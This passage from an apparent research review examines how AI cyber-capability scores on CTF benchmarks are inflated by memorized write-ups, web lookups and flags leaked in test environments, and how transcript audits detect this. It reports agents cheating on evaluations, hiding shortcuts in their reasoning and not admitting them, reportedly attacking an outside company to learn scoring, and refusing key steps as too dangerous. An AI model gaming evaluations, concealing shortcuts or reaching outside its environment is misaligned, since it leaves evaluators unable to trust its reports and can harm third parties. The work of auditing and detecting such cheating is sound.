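where t is the human time for a task, θ is the model's ability and a is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When log t equals θ, the model succeeds half the time, and that value of t is its 50% time horizon. Peters put the horizon of the best models of mid-2025 at six minutes and found that it had doubled about every five months since 2019.

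The data came from 552 tasks. The 362 shortest were mostly exercises in writing terminal commands, and the others came from the three main public CTF sets. Only Cybench's 40 tasks had times from real contests. Peters, a software engineer, estimated most of the other times with help from an AI model, using Cybench tasks as reference points for the CTF challenges. Each model attempted each task once, with a limit of 15 or 25 tool calls on the CTF sets.

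Peters considers it nearly certain that many of the tasks were in the models' training data, and says this could inflate both the success rates and the trend. The analysis doesn't correct for it. Peters caught models searching the web for write-ups several times, and then restricted their network access. A follow-up plan, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), adds repeated runs, a paid security expert to estimate times, tasks based on real software, and more log review, but no test for memorized solutions.

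A little memorization might not change a 50% horizon much. In the hypothetical example above, a one-in-ten chance of recall moves the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time from 10 minutes to only 12.5. But the method fits one curve to all the tasks, so unexpected solves on long challenges would also flatten the curve and could move the horizon further. Plotting the actual solve rates beside the fitted curve would reveal any excess of solves on long challenges.

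Comparing Peters's horizon with one from unexposed challenges doesn't show whether exposure lengthened it. Palisade Research's *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used results from the live Cyber Apocalypse contest of March 2025 and found a 50% horizon of about one hour. This is ten times Peters's figure, although memorization should have made Peters's horizon, which came from public challenges, the longer one. Palisade measured human time by the median participant, while Peters used the fastest teams. The live agents also came from teams that had entered a competition to build them, while Peters's agents were simple and had tight limits. These differences are large enough to hide any effect of exposure.

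Growth rates are easier to compare, because consistently overstating or understating task times doesn't change the doubling time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on its own suite had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, close to Peters's five months. If memorization had driven much of Peters's trend, the horizon on public tasks should have grown faster than AISI's. But AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months, which would have suggested that memorization did drive much of the trend.

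A later study by Lyptus Research, with 291 tasks and ten security professionals, found that time horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That equals about ten months of progress at the recent doubling rate, from elicitation alone. If some tasks have published solutions, part of the increase could come from longer runs making better use of them.

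### A regression that includes exposure

The time-horizon curve has no term for exposure, so it has to attribute every solve to ability. An evaluator could add exposure and the token budget:

log-odds of a solve = b₀ + b₁D + b₂E + b₃B + b₄DE + b₅DB + b₆EB + b₇DEB

D is the logarithm of human time and B is the logarithm of the token budget, each measured from its average. E is 1 if someone had published a solution before the model's training cutoff and 0 otherwise. The agents should have no web access, so that E captures only memory. If the data cover several models, each model needs its own starting level b₀. The margins of error must account for the fact that results on the same challenge tend to be correlated.

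The coefficient b₃ is the elicitation gain on an unexposed challenge of average difficulty, and b₅ is how that gain changes with difficulty. If memorization matters, b₂ should be positive. If having seen a solution helps more on hard challenges, b₄ should be positive too. The last two terms measure whether a larger budget helps more when the model has seen a solution. The hypothetical solve rates below illustrate this pattern.

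| Human time | Published solution | Small budget | Large budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| 4 hours | No | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| 4 hours | Yes | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

On the 15-minute challenges, the larger budget adds 20 points whether or not a solution has been published. On the four-hour challenges, it adds 30 points when a solution has been published and 10 when none has. An evaluator who looked only at four-hour challenges with published solutions would overstate the elicitation gain by a factor of three.

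### Easy challenges and their write-ups

The main difficulty is that exposure and human difficulty probably go together. More players solve an easy challenge, so more of them can write about it. Suppose the test set in the table has 100 challenges of each length, and that 80 of the short ones and 20 of the long ones have published solutions. With the large budget, the solve rates are

- published: (80 × 75% + 20 × 40%) / 100 = 68%
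- unpublished: (20 × 70% + 80 × 15%) / 100 = 26%

Most of the 42-point difference comes from the short challenges being easier. Publication adds only 5 points to scores on short challenges and 25 points on long ones.

Including D in the regression corrects this only if the human times are accurate and each level of difficulty has enough challenges with and without write-ups. If every short challenge had a write-up and no long one did, no regression could separate the effect of write-ups from that of difficulty. Even in this example, the 25-point effect on long challenges is estimated from 20 published ones and has a margin of error of about 23 points.

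The confound also weakens the prediction about surprising solves. If write-ups mostly cover easy challenges, memorization will mostly affect challenges that a capable agent can solve anyway, and will add few unexpected solves of hard ones. Organizers who publish solutions to every challenge reduce this problem, because even the hardest challenges then have at least one write-up.

No published study of CTF agents appears to have related success to the number of write-ups per challenge, or to have checked whether easy challenges have more write-ups. There has been a little work on challenge dates. Shao and colleagues compared their models' results with human scores in the 2022 and 2023 CSAW contests. Zhang and colleagues point out that Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 final but earned no points in the 2023 final, which took place after its training cutoff. This is consistent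 with memorization, but with so few challenges, the 2023 final may just have been harder.

The closest model for such a study comes from programming. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, took difficulty ratings from the two sites, and marked which problems appeared after the models' September 2021 cutoff. Their regression had the form

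success ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × released after cutoff

Problems that appeared more often on GitHub had higher pass rates, but only if they predated the cutoff. If GitHub presence were merely a sign that a problem was easy, it should have predicted success after the cutoff too. This check for difficulty as a confound is imperfect, because newer problems had less time to collect mentions, and a narrower range of counts makes a relationship harder to detect.

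Some of the data for a CTF version already exist. Fifteen submissions to the leaderboard of Shao and colleagues' benchmark include outcomes for individual challenges and the agents' transcripts. To measure exposure, write-ups can be matched to challenges, as Zhuo and colleagues have shown, but they matched only 3% of the write-ups they collected. A challenge without a match may therefore still have a public solution, and counting it as unexposed would make the effect of exposure look too small.

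Agents trained on a known collection of write-ups would avoid that problem. He and colleagues describe a collection of 6,188 write-ups of 4,610 challenges from 2017 to 2025, a period that includes every contest year in NYU CTF Bench. An evaluator with the list could record exactly which test challenges were in this training data, although the underlying model may have been trained on other write-ups earlier.

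Training cutoff dates are becoming less useful for most current models. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, the stated cutoffs of Anthropic's current models reach June 2026, which leaves only a few months of newer challenges for comparison. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff in the sources the review examined. Some developers also use newer data in the final stages of training. For example, Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training data ends in September 2025, but the data for its later stages runs to May 2026. An evaluator who used the earlier date would classify eight months of possibly exposed challenges as unexposed. When a model's training data is fully open, as with Olmo 3, evaluators can search it directly for each write-up.

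## What the transcripts of successful runs show

In a transcript audit, an auditor reads the record of one successful run, including the agent's commands, their output and any written reasoning, to work out where the flag came from. Finding a write-up in the model's training data doesn't show whether the model used it, and comparing solve rates can't settle that for a particular challenge either.

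### Tracing a flag to its source

Milner and colleagues built an auditing system called CTF-Abacus and reported its first results in August 2026. They ran three American models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) and three Chinese models (Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2) on 240 challenges, for 1,435 attempts in all. The challenges came from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, a small set called CTFTiny and a collection from Hack The Box. All the agents used the D-CIPHER scaffold, with a limit of $3 per attempt.

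CTF-Abacus first merges the records of D-CIPHER's planning and executing models into one sequence of actions and results. It then finds the first place where the flag appears and the agent's first submission, both of which a program can do by fixed rules. Finding the first step that really attacks the target takes judgment, so a language model does that. The label for each flag depends on where it first appeared and what came before it:

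- If the flag appeared in the target's output after an attack, the run is a genuine solve.
- If it appeared there with no attack before it, the environment exposed the flag.
- If it came from an outside source, the agent looked it up.
- If it appeared only in the agent's reasoning, a person reads the run and decides whether the agent derived, remembered or guessed it.

In a genuine solve of MOTP, the web challenge from earlier sections, the agent bypasses the login and the server then returns the flag. If someone had left the real flag among the files on the agent's disk and the agent read it there, the run would count as exposure.

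Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each judged every run independently, so that neither could favor models from its own family unnoticed. Security researchers then re-judged 92 cases without seeing the models' labels. They agreed with 93.5% of the genuine-solve labels and 86.7% of the exposure labels, consistent with 72 of 77 cases and 13 of 15. Because there were only 15 exposure cases, that agreement rate has a margin of error of about 17 points.

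Milner and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which classified each flag by keywords in the command that produced it. This barely separated the solves with an executed attack from those without support, picking out 28.2% of the first group and 29.0% of the second. For example, a command that prints the readable text inside a program may be sensible analysis, or it may reveal a flag that nobody meant to leave there.

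### Where 1,056 flags came from

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The table gives their sources according to Claude's labels and the human reviewers' decisions.

| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derived in reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed by the environment | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked in the run's context, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

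The 115 derived flags mostly reflect skill. On the challenge rev-76, for instance, all six models worked out the flag without carrying out the attack, and human reviewers confirmed the reasoning. The last four rows total 171 flags (16.2%), which Milner and colleagues call unsupported. Exposure accounts for 151 of these, compared with 17 for memory and lookup together.

Milner and colleagues report that requiring an executed attack lowered the models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6%, but their counts fit percentage points. The 286 flags recovered without an executed attack make up 27% of all recovered flags and about 20 points of the overall solve rate. The requirement also rejects the derived flags. If those flags count as solves, the reduction is about 12 points, and only about one of those points comes from memory and lookup.

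The strict rule also changed the models' ranking. The rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order. With only six models and such similar reductions, small differences could account for much of the change.

A corrected score is a lower bound on ability, because an agent that reads an exposed flag might have been able to solve the challenge anyway. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 challenges but gets ten of those flags from a leak. Counting the ten as failures gives 40%, and discarding them gives 40 out of 90, or 44%. If the agent could have solved all ten without the leak, its true score is 50%. The evaluator can check by removing the leak and rerunning those challenges.

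Some of the 151 exposures may also be legitimate solves. CTF-Abacus had no reference solutions, and in an easy challenge the intended solution may be to find the flag in a file. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that even a human reviewer can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut on trivial challenges. But the experts' disagreements suggest errors in both directions. If the experts were right each time and the same error rates held throughout, about 20 of the 151 exposures would be genuine solves, and about 50 of the 770 solves labeled genuine would not be.

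### Leaks in the test environment

Environment leaks are a third source of inflation, separate from elicitation and published solutions. CAISI found one in its own Cybench set-up, where a task's configuration file accidentally contained the flag. Agents could open the file and read the flag without having memorized it or using the internet.

Holding a test set back keeps its questions and answers out of the training data, but it doesn't remove an answer left inside the container where the agent works. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists three ways an agent can acquire an answer during a run: from the test environment, from the web, or by breaking out of the environment.

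Leaks can therefore distort the token-budget sweeps that otherwise give the cleanest estimate of elicitation gains. An agent with 50 million tokens has more time to explore its environment than one with 2.5 million. If it finds a leaked flag after 30 million tokens, the success curve rises just as it would for a working exploit. An evaluator has to read the transcripts of late successes before counting them as elicitation gains.

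Whether a leak raises a score also depends on the agent. For 40.3% of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved in the CTF-Abacus study, models obtained some flags with an executed attack and others without one. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models. An evaluator who checks a challenge with one agent may miss a leak that another agent will find. Angulo and colleagues argue that, because of this variation between runs, the makers of a benchmark can't certify it as free of acquired answers, and evaluators must check each reported score.

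AISI used a language model to monitor its own cyber evaluations for shortcuts, including web searches for solutions and attempts to make the evaluation software reveal an answer. Every model it tested attempted shortcuts. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rate of attempts for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no attempt succeeded undetected in its published results. It treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

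Even sealed tests need this kind of audit. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents attacked an outside company during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal answer keys.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) suggests planting canaries, random hidden values that an honest solver has no reason to read. If one turns up in an agent's work, the agent has reached a part of the system that should have been closed to it. The paper also recommends recording the agent's actions from outside its environment and running a separate agent whose only job is to cheat. If that agent finds no shortcut after spending $10,000, for example, an evaluator can have more confidence in ordinary runs that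 cost much less.

### CAISI's review of Cybench runs

CAISI searched for cheating in transcripts it had collected for other purposes (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Three language models reviewed each transcript using a list of known kinds of cheating, examples of each, and the challenge's write-up and reference exploit. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

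On Cybench, the review found the four runs described earlier, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which agents solved challenges with solutions from the web. In one, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up, searched it for text in the flag's format and submitted the result on its next turn. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in 0.3% of the Cybench logs, which they describe as a lower bound. Four runs at that rate implies a total of roughly 1,300. Flag guessing was far more common, and some models tried it in most of their attempts, but it never worked.

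The agents had not necessarily broken a rule, since CAISI had not told them not to look up flags or walkthroughs. CAISI has since clarified its prompts. It now lets agents in cyber evaluations install packages and visit approved websites, because it had also seen agents use the web legitimately.

CTF-Abacus found a much larger problem on the same benchmark, Cybench, where 31.0% of recovered flags were unsupported, or about 11% of all attempts. But the two audits counted different things. CAISI's 0.3% covers solutions from the internet, while most unsupported flags in CTF-Abacus came from exposure. CAISI's reviewers also had the intended solutions. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewers had been mistaking legitimate CTF solves for shortcuts, and that having the solutions made them considerably more reliable. CAISI's models were also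 older and may have been worse at finding leaks.

Checking flagged transcripts by hand removes false alarms but doesn't reveal lookups that the automated review missed. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading a sample of the transcripts that the review did not flag. Finding no lookups in a small sample wouldn't rule them out. If 3% of the unflagged transcripts contained one, a random sample of 100 would include none about 5% of the time (0.97^100), and a 3% rate would mean about 40 missed lookups in a collection the size of CAISI's.

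Transcripts can also reveal abilities that an evaluation failed to elicit. In a Cybench example from Dubois and colleagues, scores were unexpectedly low, and the logs showed agents refusing key steps as too dangerous. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

Benkraouda and colleagues used transcripts to test whether larger budgets would turn failed runs into solves. Claude Opus 4.7 hit its budget limit in 85% of its failures on their reverse-engineering challenges, but raising the limit from $3 to $5 led it to solve only 14% of the challenges it had failed with the standard prompt. The extra money may account for even fewer of these solves, because some failed runs would succeed on a second try at $3. They conclude that most failures reflected a lack of competence, although $5 is still a small budget compared with those of AISI's long runs.

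### A remembered method looks like a solve

Transcripts are much less useful for detecting memorized solutions. An agent that remembers how to solve MOTP still has to attack the server to get the flag. Because the attack comes before the flag, CTF-Abacus labels the run a genuine solve, as it would if the agent had found the bug by reading the code.

CTF-Abacus can also miss lookups, because it traces the source of the flag but not of the method. If an agent finds a write-up that omits the flag, follows its instructions and captures the flag from the target, the run again meets the definition of a genuine solve. An auditor could catch these cases by checking every page the agent opened, but there is no such record of what a model remembers.

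The 17 cases of memory and lookup are therefore a lower bound. The two that Milner and colleagues describe in detail suggest why so few were visible. In the remembered case, mentioned earlier, the agent couldn't download the program it needed. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target of a Cybench web challenge called back_to_the_past, so it went to the contest organizers' public code repository and found the flag in a write-up. Broken set-ups prevented both agents from carrying out an attack. With a working target, an agent that knew the solution could have used it and left a transcript that looked like skill.

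Let R be the number of solves that an audit identifies as memory, M the true number of solves that depended on memory, and v the share of those that leave visible evidence. If the audit makes no false accusations, then

R = v × M, so M = R / v

CTF-Abacus found nine remembered flags. If 50% of all memory-dependent solves were visible in the transcripts, the true number would be 18. If 10% were visible, it would be 90, and if 3% were, it would be 300, or 28% of all recovered flags.

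Other methods have suggested effects of that size. Lee and colleagues found that agents solved 29% fewer challenges when told not to use prior knowledge, and that they solved live challenges at less than half the rate of old ones. Both results come from older models and, as earlier sections showed, have other possible explanations. But nine visible cases among 1,056 flags don't contradict them, because an agent can remember a method without the transcript showing it.

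The number of lookups also varied widely with the set-up. There were eight in CTF-Abacus, while Lee and colleagues logged 71 with an agent instructed to begin with a web search.

### Looking for signs of a remembered method

An unusually short successful run may be a sign of memorization, and Dubois and colleagues recommend reading such runs. They also suggest checking models that solve much harder tasks while failing easier ones. EnIGMA checked for contamination in a similar way, by identifying runs that submitted the flag in a single step or without any analysis. Benkraouda and colleagues say this detects "only the most blatant recall."

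Their own data show that a short route to the flag is hard to interpret. On picoCTF challenges, agents converted the program into readable code in only 6% of successful runs and 36% of failed ones. They recognized the program's core algorithm in 77% of successful runs and 95% of failed ones. Successful agents apparently did less analysis, possibly because they remembered the answers. Opus 4.7 did reproduce two of the 27 picoCTF flags from the descriptions alone. But the failed runs were probably on harder challenges, which require more analysis. On the harder NYU challenges, the pattern reversed, and agents recognized the algorithm in 76% of successful runs and 46% of failed ones.

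A more specific sign of memorization would be an agent acting on information it has not yet seen, such as naming the vulnerable function in MOTP before opening any file. One correct guess could be luck or familiarity with common bugs, but several specific, correct guesses in a row would be hard to explain that way. An auditor could compare the order in which the agent discovers things with the same model's runs on unpublished challenges, where any correct guesses must come from general knowledge.

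Asking the model whether it used a remembered write-up is unlikely to help. AISI found that models often didn't discuss their shortcuts in their written reasoning and didn't reliably admit to them afterward. Those shortcuts were deliberate actions, and AISI could check the commands. The forecasting experiments described earlier suggest that a model may be even less likely to report that a remembered write-up influenced where it looked first.

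An evaluator could measure v directly by training a copy of an open-weight model on write-ups for a randomly chosen half of a set of new challenges, running it on both halves, and auditing the successful runs. If the half it trained on produced 40 more solves than the other, about 40 solves would have depended on the write-ups. If the audit attributed four of them to memory, v would be 10%. The value might differ for other models and for write-ups that a model read only once among trillions of words, but it would give evaluators some basis for estimating memorization from a count of visible recall.
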